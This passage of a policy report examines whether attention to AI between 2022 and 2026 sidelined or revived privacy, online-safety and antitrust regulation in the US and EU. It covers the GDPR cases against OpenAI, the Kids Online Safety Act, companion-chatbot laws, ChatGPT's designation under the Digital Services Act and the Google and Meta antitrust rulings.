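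AI is a poor explanation for the failure, because the proposal was already failing in 2022. The Commission's second reason leaves some room for indirect influence, since the recent laws it cited may include the AI Act. But Hunton's *European Commission Withdraws ePrivacy Regulation and AI Liability Directive Proposals* (2025) reports that the same announcement ended a proposed directive on liability for damage caused by AI, also for lack of agreement. If AI had been taking the place of privacy, the Commission would have had reason to keep the AI proposal. Withdrawing both is consistent with a broader wish to clear away stalled or unwelcome legislation. Because the 2002 directive remains in force, Europeans lost a possible improvement but no existing right.

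### Privacy law as a way to regulate AI

While new privacy bills failed, regulators and legislators used existing privacy laws to deal with AI. California is the clearest American case. In a 2020 ballot measure, voters created a privacy agency and told it to write rules on automated decisions. The agency finished them in 2025.

The rules have two main parts, with different start dates (MultiState, 2026). Since January 2026, companies have had to assess the risks of any use of data that seriously threatens privacy, and the first assessments are due by April 2028. From January 2027, companies that use automated technology to make significant decisions about people, such as hiring or lending, must notify them and let them opt out.

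These rules aren't purely a case of AI reviving privacy regulation, because voters called for them two years before ChatGPT. Attention to AI probably made them more important and more controversial. The agency narrowed its draft in 2025 after business groups and Governor Gavin Newsom said it went too far, and the final rules cover only technology that entirely or substantially replaces human decision-making. The privacy law still let California regulate AI decisions without a new statute.

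Other states did the same. The Future of Privacy Forum found that in 2025 new duties on high-risk AI decisions came only through existing laws. Connecticut amended its privacy act to let people opt out of decisions that are only partly automated. New Jersey proposed privacy regulations that would require companies to disclose what data they use for automated profiling and whether they have tested it for accuracy and bias. Colorado, by contrast, passed a separate AI act, but legislators delayed and then rewrote it, and it still hadn't taken effect by late 2026. The amended version will take effect in January 2027, on the same day as California's opt-out.

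These provisions also spread from state to state through privacy law. Minnesota gave people a right to question the results of automated profiling. Connecticut adopted a version of it in 2025, and Vermont copied Connecticut's in 2026. When profiling leads to an important decision about someone, Vermont's law lets that person learn the reason and see the data used, if feasible. If the decision was about housing, the person can also correct the data and have the decision reconsidered. According to Venable's *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update* (2026), privacy notices in Vermont must also state whether a company uses personal information to train large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Vermont legislators worried about AI had a reason to finish a privacy law that had stalled for two years, though it isn't known how many voted for it because of that concern.

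### Chatbots and the GDPR

European regulators applied the GDPR to chatbots within four months of ChatGPT's release. On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored access at the end of April, after giving users more information and a way to object to the use of their data for training. The order came eight days after the open letter calling for a pause in AI development, so alarm over AI's long-term risks didn't distract this regulator from present harms.

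In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) described it as the first GDPR fine for generative AI. The authority said OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without a proper legal basis and had not explained this clearly. It also accused the company of failing to report the March breach and having no system to check users' ages. The order required OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media.

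The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. According to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*, the court ruled only on the first of OpenAI's ten objections, which was about whether the Italian authority had the power to act, and treated it as deciding the whole case. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU office normally leads cases that cross borders. OpenAI had no EU office at the time of the breach but set one up in Ireland before the fine. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) stresses that the court didn't find OpenAI innocent.

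The annulment therefore left open the central question of whether a developer may train a model on personal data taken from the web without asking people first. It also exposed a weakness in enforcement that has little to do with attention to AI, since the rule about which country leads dates from the GDPR's adoption in 2016. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up the record in its subtitle, "One Fine, Zero Survivors," but this omits the €5 million fine that the Garante imposed in 2025 on Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika.

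Regulators have had more effect on training through negotiation and guidance. In June 2024 Meta postponed a plan to train its models on Europeans' public posts after Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked it to wait. That August the commission took X to court over the use of posts to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop using some of the data it had collected from European users.

The Irish commission also asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, how the GDPR applies to AI models. Under the Board's December 2024 opinion, a developer can train on personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest in doing so, can't reasonably achieve its purpose with less data, and doesn't override the rights of the people concerned. To meet the last condition, a developer might need to leave out certain sources or let people object in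 advance. The Board also warned that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, and that unlawful training can make later use of the model unlawful.

Meta went ahead with its training in May 2025, after giving Europeans notice and a form for objecting. A German consumer group asked a court in Cologne to stop it, and the court refused. Meta can train on people's public posts without their consent unless they object.

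## Has AI sidelined or revived rules for online platforms?

The US House of Representatives has yet to vote on a comprehensive privacy law, but in June 2026 it passed a package of online safety rules for children. The package also covers AI chatbots, and that same month the White House was offering to support children's online safety rules in exchange for limits on state AI laws. Because American legislators now draft and bargain over platform and AI bills together, AI may take legislative time from a platform bill one year and bring it support the next. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) predates ChatGPT, so the question there is whether attention to AI has affected its enforcement.

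### Why the Kids Online Safety Act stalled

Senators from both parties have been trying to pass the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) since 2022. Its central provision, a "duty of care," would require platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to minors, including eating disorders and depression. The Senate passed the bill 91 to 3 in July 2024, but House leaders opposed it and it died at the end of the year. Speaker Mike Johnson wanted to be sure it didn't "open the door for violations of free speech," according to The Record's *Kids' online safety bill faces dim prospects of passage this session*.

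Johnson objected to the bill's content, and many opponents outside Congress share his objection. They expect companies that fear large fines to remove lawful material, such as information about being gay or advice on healthy eating. Platforms would also have to work out which users are minors, probably by collecting identity documents or face scans. Neither problem is related to AI. Congress passed no major AI law in 2024, so no such law took KOSA's place on the House floor.

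On 29 June 2026 the House passed the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act by 267 votes to 117. According to Stanciuc's *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (2026), this was the full chamber's first vote on children's online safety. The act includes a version of KOSA without the duty of care. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) explains that platforms would instead need "reasonable policies" on dangers such as sexual exploitation, threats of violence and drug sales. The act would also require parental controls for AI chatbots.

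Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, who has led the effort to pass KOSA, called the House version "toothless." Still, the two chambers were closer than in 2024. House negotiators had agreed to let states pass stricter laws and to hold platforms responsible for what they should know about a user's age, not only what they do know. The Record gives much of the credit for the change on state laws to parents whose children died after bullying, blackmail or exposure to harmful content online.

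On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee approved its own KOSA, with the duty of care. The bill had 75 cosponsors, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. At the same session the committee approved three bills on children and AI:

- The CHATBOT Act would require a parent's consent before a minor opens a chatbot account.
- The Youth AI Privacy Act would ban advertising to minors through chatbots and limit how long companies keep what children tell them.
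- The Children's Artificial Intelligence Toy Safety Act would order a study of the risks of toys with built-in AI.

The committee handled old and new subjects in one morning, as Baumgartner and Jones's account of specialist committees would predict, but time was short on the Senate floor. CT Mirror (2026) pointed out that Congress would return in September with only a few weeks to fund the government before leaving to campaign. Josh Withrow of the R Street Institute, who opposes the duty of care, told The Record that majority leader John Thune might not want to use floor time for a long procedural fight over the bill.

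AI may have used up some of that time in the autumn, when Thune was also negotiating an AI safety bill. But in August, weeks before the alarm over AI agents, people on both sides of the KOSA debate thought the bill would struggle to pass. Even if the Senate voted on KOSA, it and the House would still have to agree on the duty of care. Unless they do so before the new Congress begins in January 2027, KOSA will lapse again.

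### Trading child safety for limits on state AI laws

The Trump administration had its own reason to want a child safety law. In June 2026 it was negotiating a package that would pass three online safety measures in exchange for blocking state regulation of AI for three years, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026). Blackburn led the drafting. *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) lists the three measures as the Senate's KOSA, an act on app stores and the NO FAKES Act, which would give people rights over AI copies of their voice and likeness.

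The bargain brought KOSA a sign of White House support for its duty of care, which House leaders had resisted for years. A senator thanked the White House for that support in the Congressional Record (2026) for 17 June. But the bargain also tied KOSA to preemption of state AI laws, which the Senate had overwhelmingly rejected in 2025. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reported that child safety groups disliked overriding state laws and that White House officials disagreed about how many AI laws to override.

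The House then voted for a bill that lets states go further than the federal standard on children's safety. Axios reported in *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026) that key senators gave it little chance in its current form. The wish to promote AI had brought an older bill a powerful ally, but that support also brought a dispute on a scale the bill hadn't faced before.

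### Section 230 in Congress and the courts

AI also gave critics of Section 230, the law that shields online services from most lawsuits over what users post, a new argument. In June 2023 Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a lead sponsor of KOSA, introduced a bill to deny that protection to companies whose generative AI causes harm. Hawley asked the Senate to pass it without a recorded vote that December, but Ted Cruz objected. In May 2024 the leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee proposed ending Section 230 at the end of 2025, to force Congress to write a replacement. The House never voted on it.

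These attempts came when attention to AI was high, and they failed much as earlier ones had. Meanwhile, judges have narrowed the section without waiting for Congress. On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that Section 230 is a defense against liability and doesn't protect companies from being sued. The ruling let thousands of lawsuits against social media companies go ahead. In *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230*, a post on the blog Techdirt, Masnick (2026) argues that this removes the section's main benefit, which was to end weak cases before legal costs mount. Masnick has long defended the section, but its critics could agree about the effect and welcome it.

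In Congress, reformers have turned to a narrower exception. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) describes a bill by Hawley and Democrat Richard Durbin that would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that knowingly or recklessly helped it happen. In mid-November the bill was part of a proposed amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Hawley chairs a subcommittee, with Durbin as its senior Democrat, that has spent much of the past two years on harm to children online, including from chatbots. Durbin retires in January, so the effort will lose a main sponsor for reasons unrelated to AI.

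### Fake images and the Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act of 2025 is the best American example of AI reviving a stalled platform debate. Members of Congress had tried and failed since 2016 to make it a federal crime to publish someone's intimate images without consent. In October 2023, a high school student in Texas used an AI app to make fake nude pictures of classmates, including 14-year-old Elliston Berry, whose family spent months trying to get Snapchat to remove the pictures. Senator Ted Cruz introduced the bill in June 2024 and cited her case as a reason for it.

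The law covers real and AI-made images. It makes publishing such images, or threatening to, a crime. Platforms must remove them within 48 hours of a request and make reasonable efforts to remove copies. They had until 19 May 2026 to set up a way to receive requests. The FTC enforces the removal duty under its ordinary consumer protection powers. The procedure resembles the one in American copyright law since 1998, under which rights holders ask websites to take down infringing copies.

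The evidence for revival is good by the standard set out earlier. Supporters gave AI as their reason for the bill, its text also covers the older problem, and after years without progress on the issue, it became law 11 months after its introduction. But the bill had other help, including a public campaign by Melania Trump. AI fakes also made the cause easier to support, because defenders of free speech can hardly argue that the victim agreed to a fabricated picture.

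The same concern has not been enough to pass the DEFIANCE Act, which would let people sue over AI-made intimate images of themselves. The Senate passed it in January 2026, when users of the chatbot Grok were making such images in large numbers. The House hadn't taken it up by mid-November, when campaigners held a press conference to demand a vote.

Minnesota went further than Congress by banning "nudify" apps, which make clothed people appear naked. Grok's developer, xAI, sued three days before the law was due to take effect, and a federal judge refused to block it on such short notice. Masnick (2026) says in *Judge To xAI* that the law has a constitutional problem because it isn't limited to images made without consent.

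### A chatbot law, clause by clause

State legislators introduced more than 100 bills on companion chatbots in the first half of 2026. Brennen found that 14 became law, six in states that Democrats fully control and eight in states that Republicans fully control. Most build on laws that California and New York passed in 2025. Republican bills are more likely to require strict age checks and parental oversight.

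California's law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It leaves out customer service bots, video game characters that talk only about the game, and simple voice assistants. The table lists its main clauses beside similar rules for platforms.

| What a chatbot operator must do | Nearest platform rule or practice |
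|---|---|
| Tell users the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person might be misled | California's 2018 ban on using undisclosed bots to sell things or influence votes |
| Keep and publish a protocol against content on suicide and self-harm, and refer users at risk to crisis services | Helpline messages that large social networks show voluntarily |
| Remind users known to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human | Warnings to minors after three hours of use, in a California social media law |
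| Take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images, or telling a known minor to have sex | Age limits on pornography sites |
| Warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors | Minnesota's health warnings on social media |
| From July 2027, report each year on crisis referrals | Transparency reports under the DSA |
| Face lawsuits from people the violation injured, for at least $1,000 per violation | No equivalent in California's 2024 law on addictive feeds, which only the attorney general enforces |

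SB 243 doesn't cite these rules as its sources, so the argument that it reused them depends on resemblance. The bot rule is the most convincing match, since it is an older law from the same state with nearly the same purpose. The three-hour reminder is harder to trace to an older law. Governor Newsom signed the chatbot law and the social media warning law on the same day in October 2025, so neither can be the older model for the other. Legislators were applying the same ideas about children and screens to two products at once.

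The law is weaker than related platform rules in one respect, because it protects only users whom the operator knows to be minors. House negotiators on KOSA gave up that standard in 2026 because a company can avoid knowing a user's age by not asking. An early draft of the law would also have restricted rewards given at unpredictable intervals to keep people talking, but legislators dropped that clause. The CHATBOT Act in Congress would let parents turn off reward features, according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*.

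The right to sue is the boldest clause. Business groups fought such a right in Washington state's privacy bill, and the Senate Commerce Committee removed one from the Youth AI Privacy Act, as EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) reports. Chatbot rules may also be easier to defend than platform rules. A social network can say that a user wrote the harmful post and invoke Section 230, whereas a chatbot's words come from the company's own product. Courts haven't fully settled that point.

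### The Meta settlement and children's health

The largest American action against a platform in 2026 had little to do with AI. On 18 August Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, went on trial in Oakland, California, in a case four states had brought over harm to children. Eight days later it settled with 52 attorneys general from the states, the territories and Washington, DC. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Meta will pay up to $17.1 billion. It will also restrict teenagers' night-time access, daily use and notifications, verify users' ages and add parental controls. An independent auditor will check its compliance. Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

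Dozens of states sued Meta in October 2023, about a week before President Biden's order on AI and the Bletchley summit. They relied on consumer protection statutes and a 1998 children's privacy law. If attention to AI had generally drawn officials away from platforms, we would expect to see it that month. But attorneys general have their own staff and don't need legislative floor time, so their persistence is little evidence of how AI affected legislatures.

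The settlement is part of a wider shift among governments toward justifying platform rules on public health grounds. In *Unpacking the Public Health Turn in Internet Regulation*, Alvarez Ugarte (2026) compares the settlement to the one American states reached with tobacco companies in 1998. The paper lists 77 bills and statutes, mostly from US states, that treat online services as a health risk, including age bans, health warnings and limits on endless feeds. Alvarez Ugarte accepts that health is a legitimate reason to regulate but wants each restriction justified on its own, because these services also carry speech. The health rationale could later extend to adults.

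This change also began independently of AI. The US surgeon general warned about social media and young people's mental health on 23 May 2023, a week before the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk from AI. Both warnings got wide coverage, and policy on children's use of social media kept expanding for three years. Ideas have since moved from platform policy into AI policy. Senator Tammy Duckworth, who sponsored the AI toy bill, argues that toy safety rules cover choking and toxic materials but not emotional harm.

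Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and AI and data centers were a major factor for more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate both AI companies and platforms' role in elections. Some advocates worry that AI will crowd out the older tech policy agenda. Marwick (2026), in *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI*, asks the new majority for a privacy law, access to platform data for researchers, and disclosure of how much social media activity comes from bots.

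How the House organizes its work could matter more than the promises. Its likely speaker, Hakeem Jeffries, declined in October to rule out a special panel on AI, but some incoming chairs have lobbied against one to protect their committees' authority. A separate panel might leave the Energy and Commerce Committee more time for platforms, but it might also remove the chatbot provisions from platform bills, which link those bills to AI, the subject voters care about.

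### Enforcing the Digital Services Act

The European Commission opened its first formal case under the Digital Services Act (DSA), against the social network X, in December 2023.

| Service | Case opened | Furthest step by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| X | December 2023 | €120 million fine, December 2025 |
| TikTok | February 2024 | Binding promises on its advertising archive, December 2025; other issues open |
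| AliExpress | March 2024 | Binding promises on some issues and a preliminary finding on another, June 2025 |
| TikTok Lite | April 2024 | Binding promise to withdraw a rewards scheme, August 2024 |
| Facebook and Instagram | April and May 2024 | Preliminary findings, October 2025 |
| Temu | October 2024 | Preliminary finding, July 2025 |
| TikTok (elections) | December 2024 | Under investigation |
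| Four pornography sites | May 2025 | Under investigation |

The Commission opened seven cases in 2024, counting the two against Meta separately. In 2025 it opened four, all on the same day. It issued only one fine in the period, two years after opening the case. The fine concerned X's paid "verified" badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data, none of which involves AI.

AI could have slowed this work, because the same Commission department, DG CONNECT, enforces the DSA against the largest services and houses the AI Office, which was preparing to supervise AI models in those years. The DSA's duties began only in 2023, so its enforcement can't be compared with a period before ChatGPT, but the GDPR offers a rough substitute. Ireland's data protection authority, which supervises many of the large American companies, issued its first fine against one of them in 2020, about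 two and a half years after the GDPR began to apply. The first DSA fine took 27 months. GDPR enforcement started slowly before AI was a major issue, so the DSA's slow start isn't evidence that AI crowded it out.

Other pressures on the Commission are easier to document. In February 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs over foreign rules that burden American technology companies. Weeks after the Commission fined X, the US government barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who championed the DSA, from entering the country. Records showing that DG CONNECT moved investigators from platform cases to the AI Office would be far better evidence of crowding out than the number of cases.

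### Grok and ChatGPT as platform cases

AI has also led to new enforcement under the DSA. On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened a case against X over sexual images that people made with Grok. It is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks before building Grok's functions into the network, as the DSA requires of the largest platforms. The DSA sets no deadline for ending such a case. Like Ofcom in Britain, the Commission could act quickly because Grok was part of a social network that existing law covered.

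ChatGPT was harder to bring under the DSA because OpenAI offers it as a separate service. In October 2025 OpenAI disclosed that ChatGPT's search feature had 120.4 million monthly users in the EU, nearly three times the threshold for the DSA's strictest rules. The legal question was whether a service that writes an answer instead of listing links is an "online search engine." Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that it is, because the definition should depend on what a service does for its users. The DSA's wording supports this reading, since it covers results "in any format."

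On 31 August 2026 the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first time it had put an AI chatbot in the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act (DSA). ChatGPT had 159.1 million monthly users in the EU by then, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). In February the Commission had been aiming to decide by the end of March, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’* (2026). Vermeulen and Lemoine had published options for designating ChatGPT three years before the Commission did so, as they note in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026).

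The Commission designated Reddit and Roblox on the same day as ChatGPT, bringing the number of services in the top tier of the Digital Services Act to 28, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). All three have until about the end of December 2026 to comply, so OpenAI's first systemic risk assessment and first audit are still to come. The EU designated ChatGPT without new legislation, whereas Britain had to pass an act before it could extend its Online Safety Act to standalone chatbots. The EU's route was quicker to start but depends on a chatbot having a search function and enough users.

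The Commission also proposed new platform rules in September 2026, the month of the alarm over AI agents. Its EU KIDS Act would set a minimum age of 15 for accounts on social networks and video-sharing services, according to Buza and Yönt Gökcen (2026), in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had promised a year earlier to consult experts on an age limit, so the proposal was well under way before the alarm. Its progress through the European Parliament and the Council, alongside any new AI measures, will be the first evidence of whether a platform bill slows down in the EU when AI is at the top of the agenda.

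## Has AI helped or hindered action against dominant technology companies?

Concern about AI brought some platform bills new support in 2025 and 2026. The main American competition bill, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, came too early to benefit. Congress adjourned in December 2022, about three weeks after ChatGPT's release, without passing it.

### The competition bill of 2022

The act would have stopped the largest technology companies from favoring their own products on their own platforms, much as the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) does. Google, for example, could not have put its own reviews above other companies' in search results, according to Axios' *Congress' push to regulate Big Tech is fizzling out* (2022). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 16 to 6 in January 2022, and the House Judiciary Committee had approved a similar one the previous summer.

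The bill's supporters lacked both votes and time. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, wanted 60 senators, enough to end debate, to back the bill before he scheduled a vote. A *Washington Post* count that July found fewer. The Senate was also busy with a bill on chip manufacturing, protection for same-sex marriage and a large tax and spending package, the Inflation Reduction Act. The Washington Times (2022) reported that Amy Klobuchar, the bill's lead Democratic sponsor, blamed the priority her party gave to that package.

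The Senate never voted on the bill, so nobody can check whether it had the 60 supporters it needed. If it did, it failed because the calendar was crowded, which would be a case of crowding out that AI didn't cause. Otherwise, more floor time would have made little difference. Don't Break What Works (2022), an industry campaign against the bill, favored the second explanation, saying that senators of both parties disliked the bill and citing worries about security, privacy and content moderation.

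Klobuchar and the Republican Chuck Grassley introduced the bill again in June 2023, when AI was high on the agenda, and it again failed to reach the floor. Republicans controlled the House by then, and Jim Jordan, the new chairman of its Judiciary Committee, had opposed the earlier antitrust bills. AI may have taken some of the Senate's time, but the bill already had less chance in the House than before.

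### Google search and the rise of chatbots

Antitrust lawsuits take years, long enough for AI to change the cases while they were in court. The Justice Department and a group of states sued Google over search in October 2020. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally protected its monopoly by paying phone makers, wireless carriers and browser developers to make it the default search engine, under exclusive contracts that covered about half of all American searches.

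No witness at the 2023 trial on whether Google had broken the law described generative AI as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the 2025 hearing on remedies did. Mehta (2025) recounts this change in *United States v. Google LLC* and concludes that AI "changed the course of this case." AI affected the remedies in two opposite ways.

AI was one reason Mehta was cautious when the government asked him to ban most of Google's payments for default placement, which came to more than $26 billion in 2021. The government argued that phone makers and browser developers would look for other search engines if Google couldn't pay them. Mehta thought this argument was sound but saw two dangers. Many distributors would keep Google as the default anyway because users prefer it, and Google would then get the same searches for free. Distributors that lost the money might also raise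 phone prices or cut back on new products.

AI made it easier for Mehta to let Google keep paying for default placement. At the time of the first trial, investors avoided search companies. By 2025 they were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI products that could compete with search engines, and Mehta hoped that Google wouldn't outbid these rivals for default placement. He left open the possibility of banning the payments if competition did not recover.

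Mehta's reasons for letting Google keep its Chrome browser had less to do with AI. Under a 2001 appeals court decision in the Microsoft case, a breakup requires a clear causal link between the illegal conduct and the monopoly. Mehta found that Google also owed its position to a better product and lawful business decisions. He added that Chrome depends heavily on Google's other systems, so a sale could damage it.

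The rise of chatbots also led Mehta to extend the remedies to AI products, because Google could use its power in search to win that new market. The order bars exclusive contracts for Google's Gemini app as well as for search. A phone maker can now license Google's app store without installing Gemini, and can install ChatGPT alongside Google Search.

Companies that qualify as competitors can also get some of Google's data. They receive one copy of part of its search index, which lists web addresses and details such as when Google last visited each page, but not the pages themselves. They also receive some records of what users search for and click on. This could help AI companies, since chatbots often search the web to make their answers more accurate and current. But Mehta refused to make Google share the user data it uses to train Gemini models, because he found the chatbot market highly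 competitive and saw no clear advantage for Gemini.

Critics thought the court's restraint mattered more than its extension of the remedies to AI. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect* objects that the remedies leave the conduct at the center of the case untouched. Sharma (2025), in *US Court's Remedies Not Enough Given Google Can Continue to Pay*, notes that Google may also pay for default placement of its AI services, provided the deals aren't exclusive. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a campaign group, called the arguments about AI "speculative." The Reason Foundation's *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition* argues instead that new technology did more to restore competition than the court could.

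The figures available in 2025 supported both sides, depending on what counted as a search. Brookings' *Google decision demonstrates need to overhaul competition policy for AI era* cites a study that put Google at about 14 billion searches a day, 373 times as many as ChatGPT, which implies fewer than 40 million a day on ChatGPT. But Google's own estimate, which Mehta cites, gave ChatGPT about 1.2 billion queries a day in March 2025, making Google only about 12 times as large. The 1.2 billion includes requests to write an email or fix computer code, which were never part of the search market.

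The other evidence before Mehta was also mixed. An Apple executive testified that Google searches in the Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots. But AI Overviews had increased Google's US searches by 1.5 to 2%, and chatbots had taken few of the commercial searches that earn Google its advertising revenue. Mehta admitted that the case required him to look into a "crystal ball," according to Tech Policy Press's *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google*.

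It is not yet clear whether his prediction was right. ChatGPT's search feature has since gained users quickly in the EU, but Google may be growing as well.

### Google's advertising business

AI played a smaller part in the second Google case, which concerns the technology that places advertisements on websites. Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolized the market for the software that websites use to manage their advertising space and the market for the exchanges that auction that space to advertisers. She also found that Google had illegally tied its products in the two markets together.

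The Justice Department wanted Google to sell its exchange, AdX, and argued in its brief that milder remedies would turn the court and the government into long-term "ad tech bureaucrats." On 2 September 2026 Brinkema rejected every proposed sale. Google must instead let rival exchanges connect to its website software on the same terms as AdX, for six years rather than the 15 the government had asked for.

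AI was one of Judge Brinkema's reasons for sparing Google's ad tech. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) calls this part of the ruling underreported. Brinkema thought AI could "threaten the stability and growth" of display advertising on the open web, though she accepted that it was less developed there than in search. Google had similarly argued in its brief that AI was already changing competition in the field.

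Brinkema would probably have decided against a sale even without AI, because she had several other reasons, any of which made one difficult to order. She found a sale too complex, noted that the government had no committed buyer, and agreed with Google that courts don't order breakups in tying cases. She also thought that rules on sharing data and connecting rivals' systems would achieve the same result. TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law* quotes her conclusion that a sale was "neither realistic nor needed."

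Montoya rejects the whole approach, arguing that Google has repeatedly replaced one unfair tactic with another and that the market is stable only because a monopolist controls it. Law360 reported in *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal* that the Justice Department praised the remedies but left itself room to appeal.

### Meta and the algorithm

The FTC lost its case against Meta on 18 November 2025. It had sued in December 2020, claiming that Meta protected a monopoly by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The FTC defined the market as apps for keeping up with friends and family, which left out TikTok and YouTube.

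In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that this market no longer existed separately. He found that Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram looking at content from friends. They mostly watched short videos from strangers, as they did on TikTok. With TikTok and YouTube included in the market, Meta had about 30% of the time people spent, too low a share for a monopoly. With TikTok but not YouTube included, the FTC's own expert put Meta's share at 54%, which Boasberg also considered too low.

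AI helped Meta win its case through the algorithms that choose which videos to show. Boasberg lists better algorithms among six changes that made the apps alike, along with smartphones, faster mobile data and people's growing reluctance to post publicly. But TikTok reached the United States in 2018 and Instagram copied its format in 2020, both before ChatGPT was released, so neither warnings about AI nor excitement over chatbots in Washington explains the result.

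The law also made delay harmful to the FTC's case. Skadden's *FTC Loses Retroactive Merger Challenge* (2025) explains that the agency had to prove a current or imminent violation, not just that Meta was a monopoly when it bought the two companies. Changes in the market up to 2025 could therefore weaken a case about purchases made in 2012 and 2014. The FTC had also approved both purchases at the time.

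### The FTC and the White House

Meanwhile, the FTC had begun to examine AI as a market of its own. In January 2024, under Lina Khan, it ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about their partnerships. It used a 1914 power to study industries, a clear case of applying an old tool to AI. FTC staff published their report in January 2025, days before President Trump took office.

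The report covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. In each, a cloud company invested in a developer that needed enormous computing power. The developers agreed to spend much of the money on their investors' own cloud services. The cloud companies also got rights to a share of revenue or ownership, some say in the developers' decisions, and access to their sensitive technical and business information.

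FTC staff warned that these deals could make it harder for other developers to get computing power and skilled engineers, make it costly for partners to switch cloud providers, and give investors information their rivals couldn't get. Staff accused nobody of breaking the law. All five commissioners voted to release the study, though two Republicans disagreed with part of it. Britain's competition authority, which reviewed several of the same deals as possible mergers, also blocked none.

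By late 2025 some observers thought AI had ended the political support needed for action against dominant technology companies. Left-wing critics of monopoly and right-wing populists had both wanted to break up these companies. Axios' *How AI fractured the bipartisan anti-Big Tech alliance* (2025) reported that this alliance had fallen apart as the Trump administration embraced AI and its leading companies. The same week, the Justice Department approved Google's $32 billion purchase of Wiz, a cybersecurity company. Nidhi Hegde of the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against monopolies, said Trump had "dropped any pretense" of opposing the companies' power unless they crossed him.

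Axios also gives reasons for the split that have little to do with AI. Many conservatives had supported antitrust action because they thought platforms censored them, and that complaint faded once companies changed their policies. The companies had also settled lawsuits with Trump and donated to his planned White House ballroom. Brad Littlejohn of American Compass, a conservative think tank, offered a cynical explanation, that executives had won over the White House, and a charitable one, that AI was new enough to justify pausing technology regulation.

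The alliance may have been weaker than accounts of its end imply, since it couldn't secure a Senate vote in 2022. Enforcement also continued after the alliance weakened. On 3 November 2025, four days before the Axios article, the Justice Department (2025) filed its proposed judgment in the advertising case, and the plaintiffs were still asking Brinkema to order a sale. In January 2026 the FTC appealed its loss to Meta. But these cases began before Trump's second term, and continuing a case takes less political will than starting one. New cases against technology companies and the treatment of new mergers would be better evidence of how far policy had changed.

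### Does the EU's Digital Markets Act cover AI?

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) doesn't mention generative AI. Its duties apply to "core platform services," a fixed list of ten kinds of service written before ChatGPT was released. The European Commission decides which companies are gatekeepers and which of their services must follow the rules. An AI product can come under the law in several ways.

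| Way into the DMA | What it could cover | What the Commission has done |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a service already on the gatekeeper list | AI summaries inside Google Search | Treats AI features of listed services as covered |
| Duties that a listed service owes to rivals | Competing assistants on Android phones | Opened two proceedings on Google in January 2026 |
| Virtual assistants | A chatbot that carries out tasks through other services or devices | Named none in the first round, in 2023 |
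| Online search engines | A chatbot that searches the web | Named only Google Search in 2023 |
| Cloud computing | The computing services on which AI models run | Began investigating Amazon and Microsoft in November 2025 |

The DMA defines a virtual assistant as software that responds to requests by giving access to other services or controlling devices. An AI agent that books a train ticket seems to qualify, but a chatbot that only writes an answer may not. As companies turn chatbots into agents, the older definition covers more of them without any change to the law.

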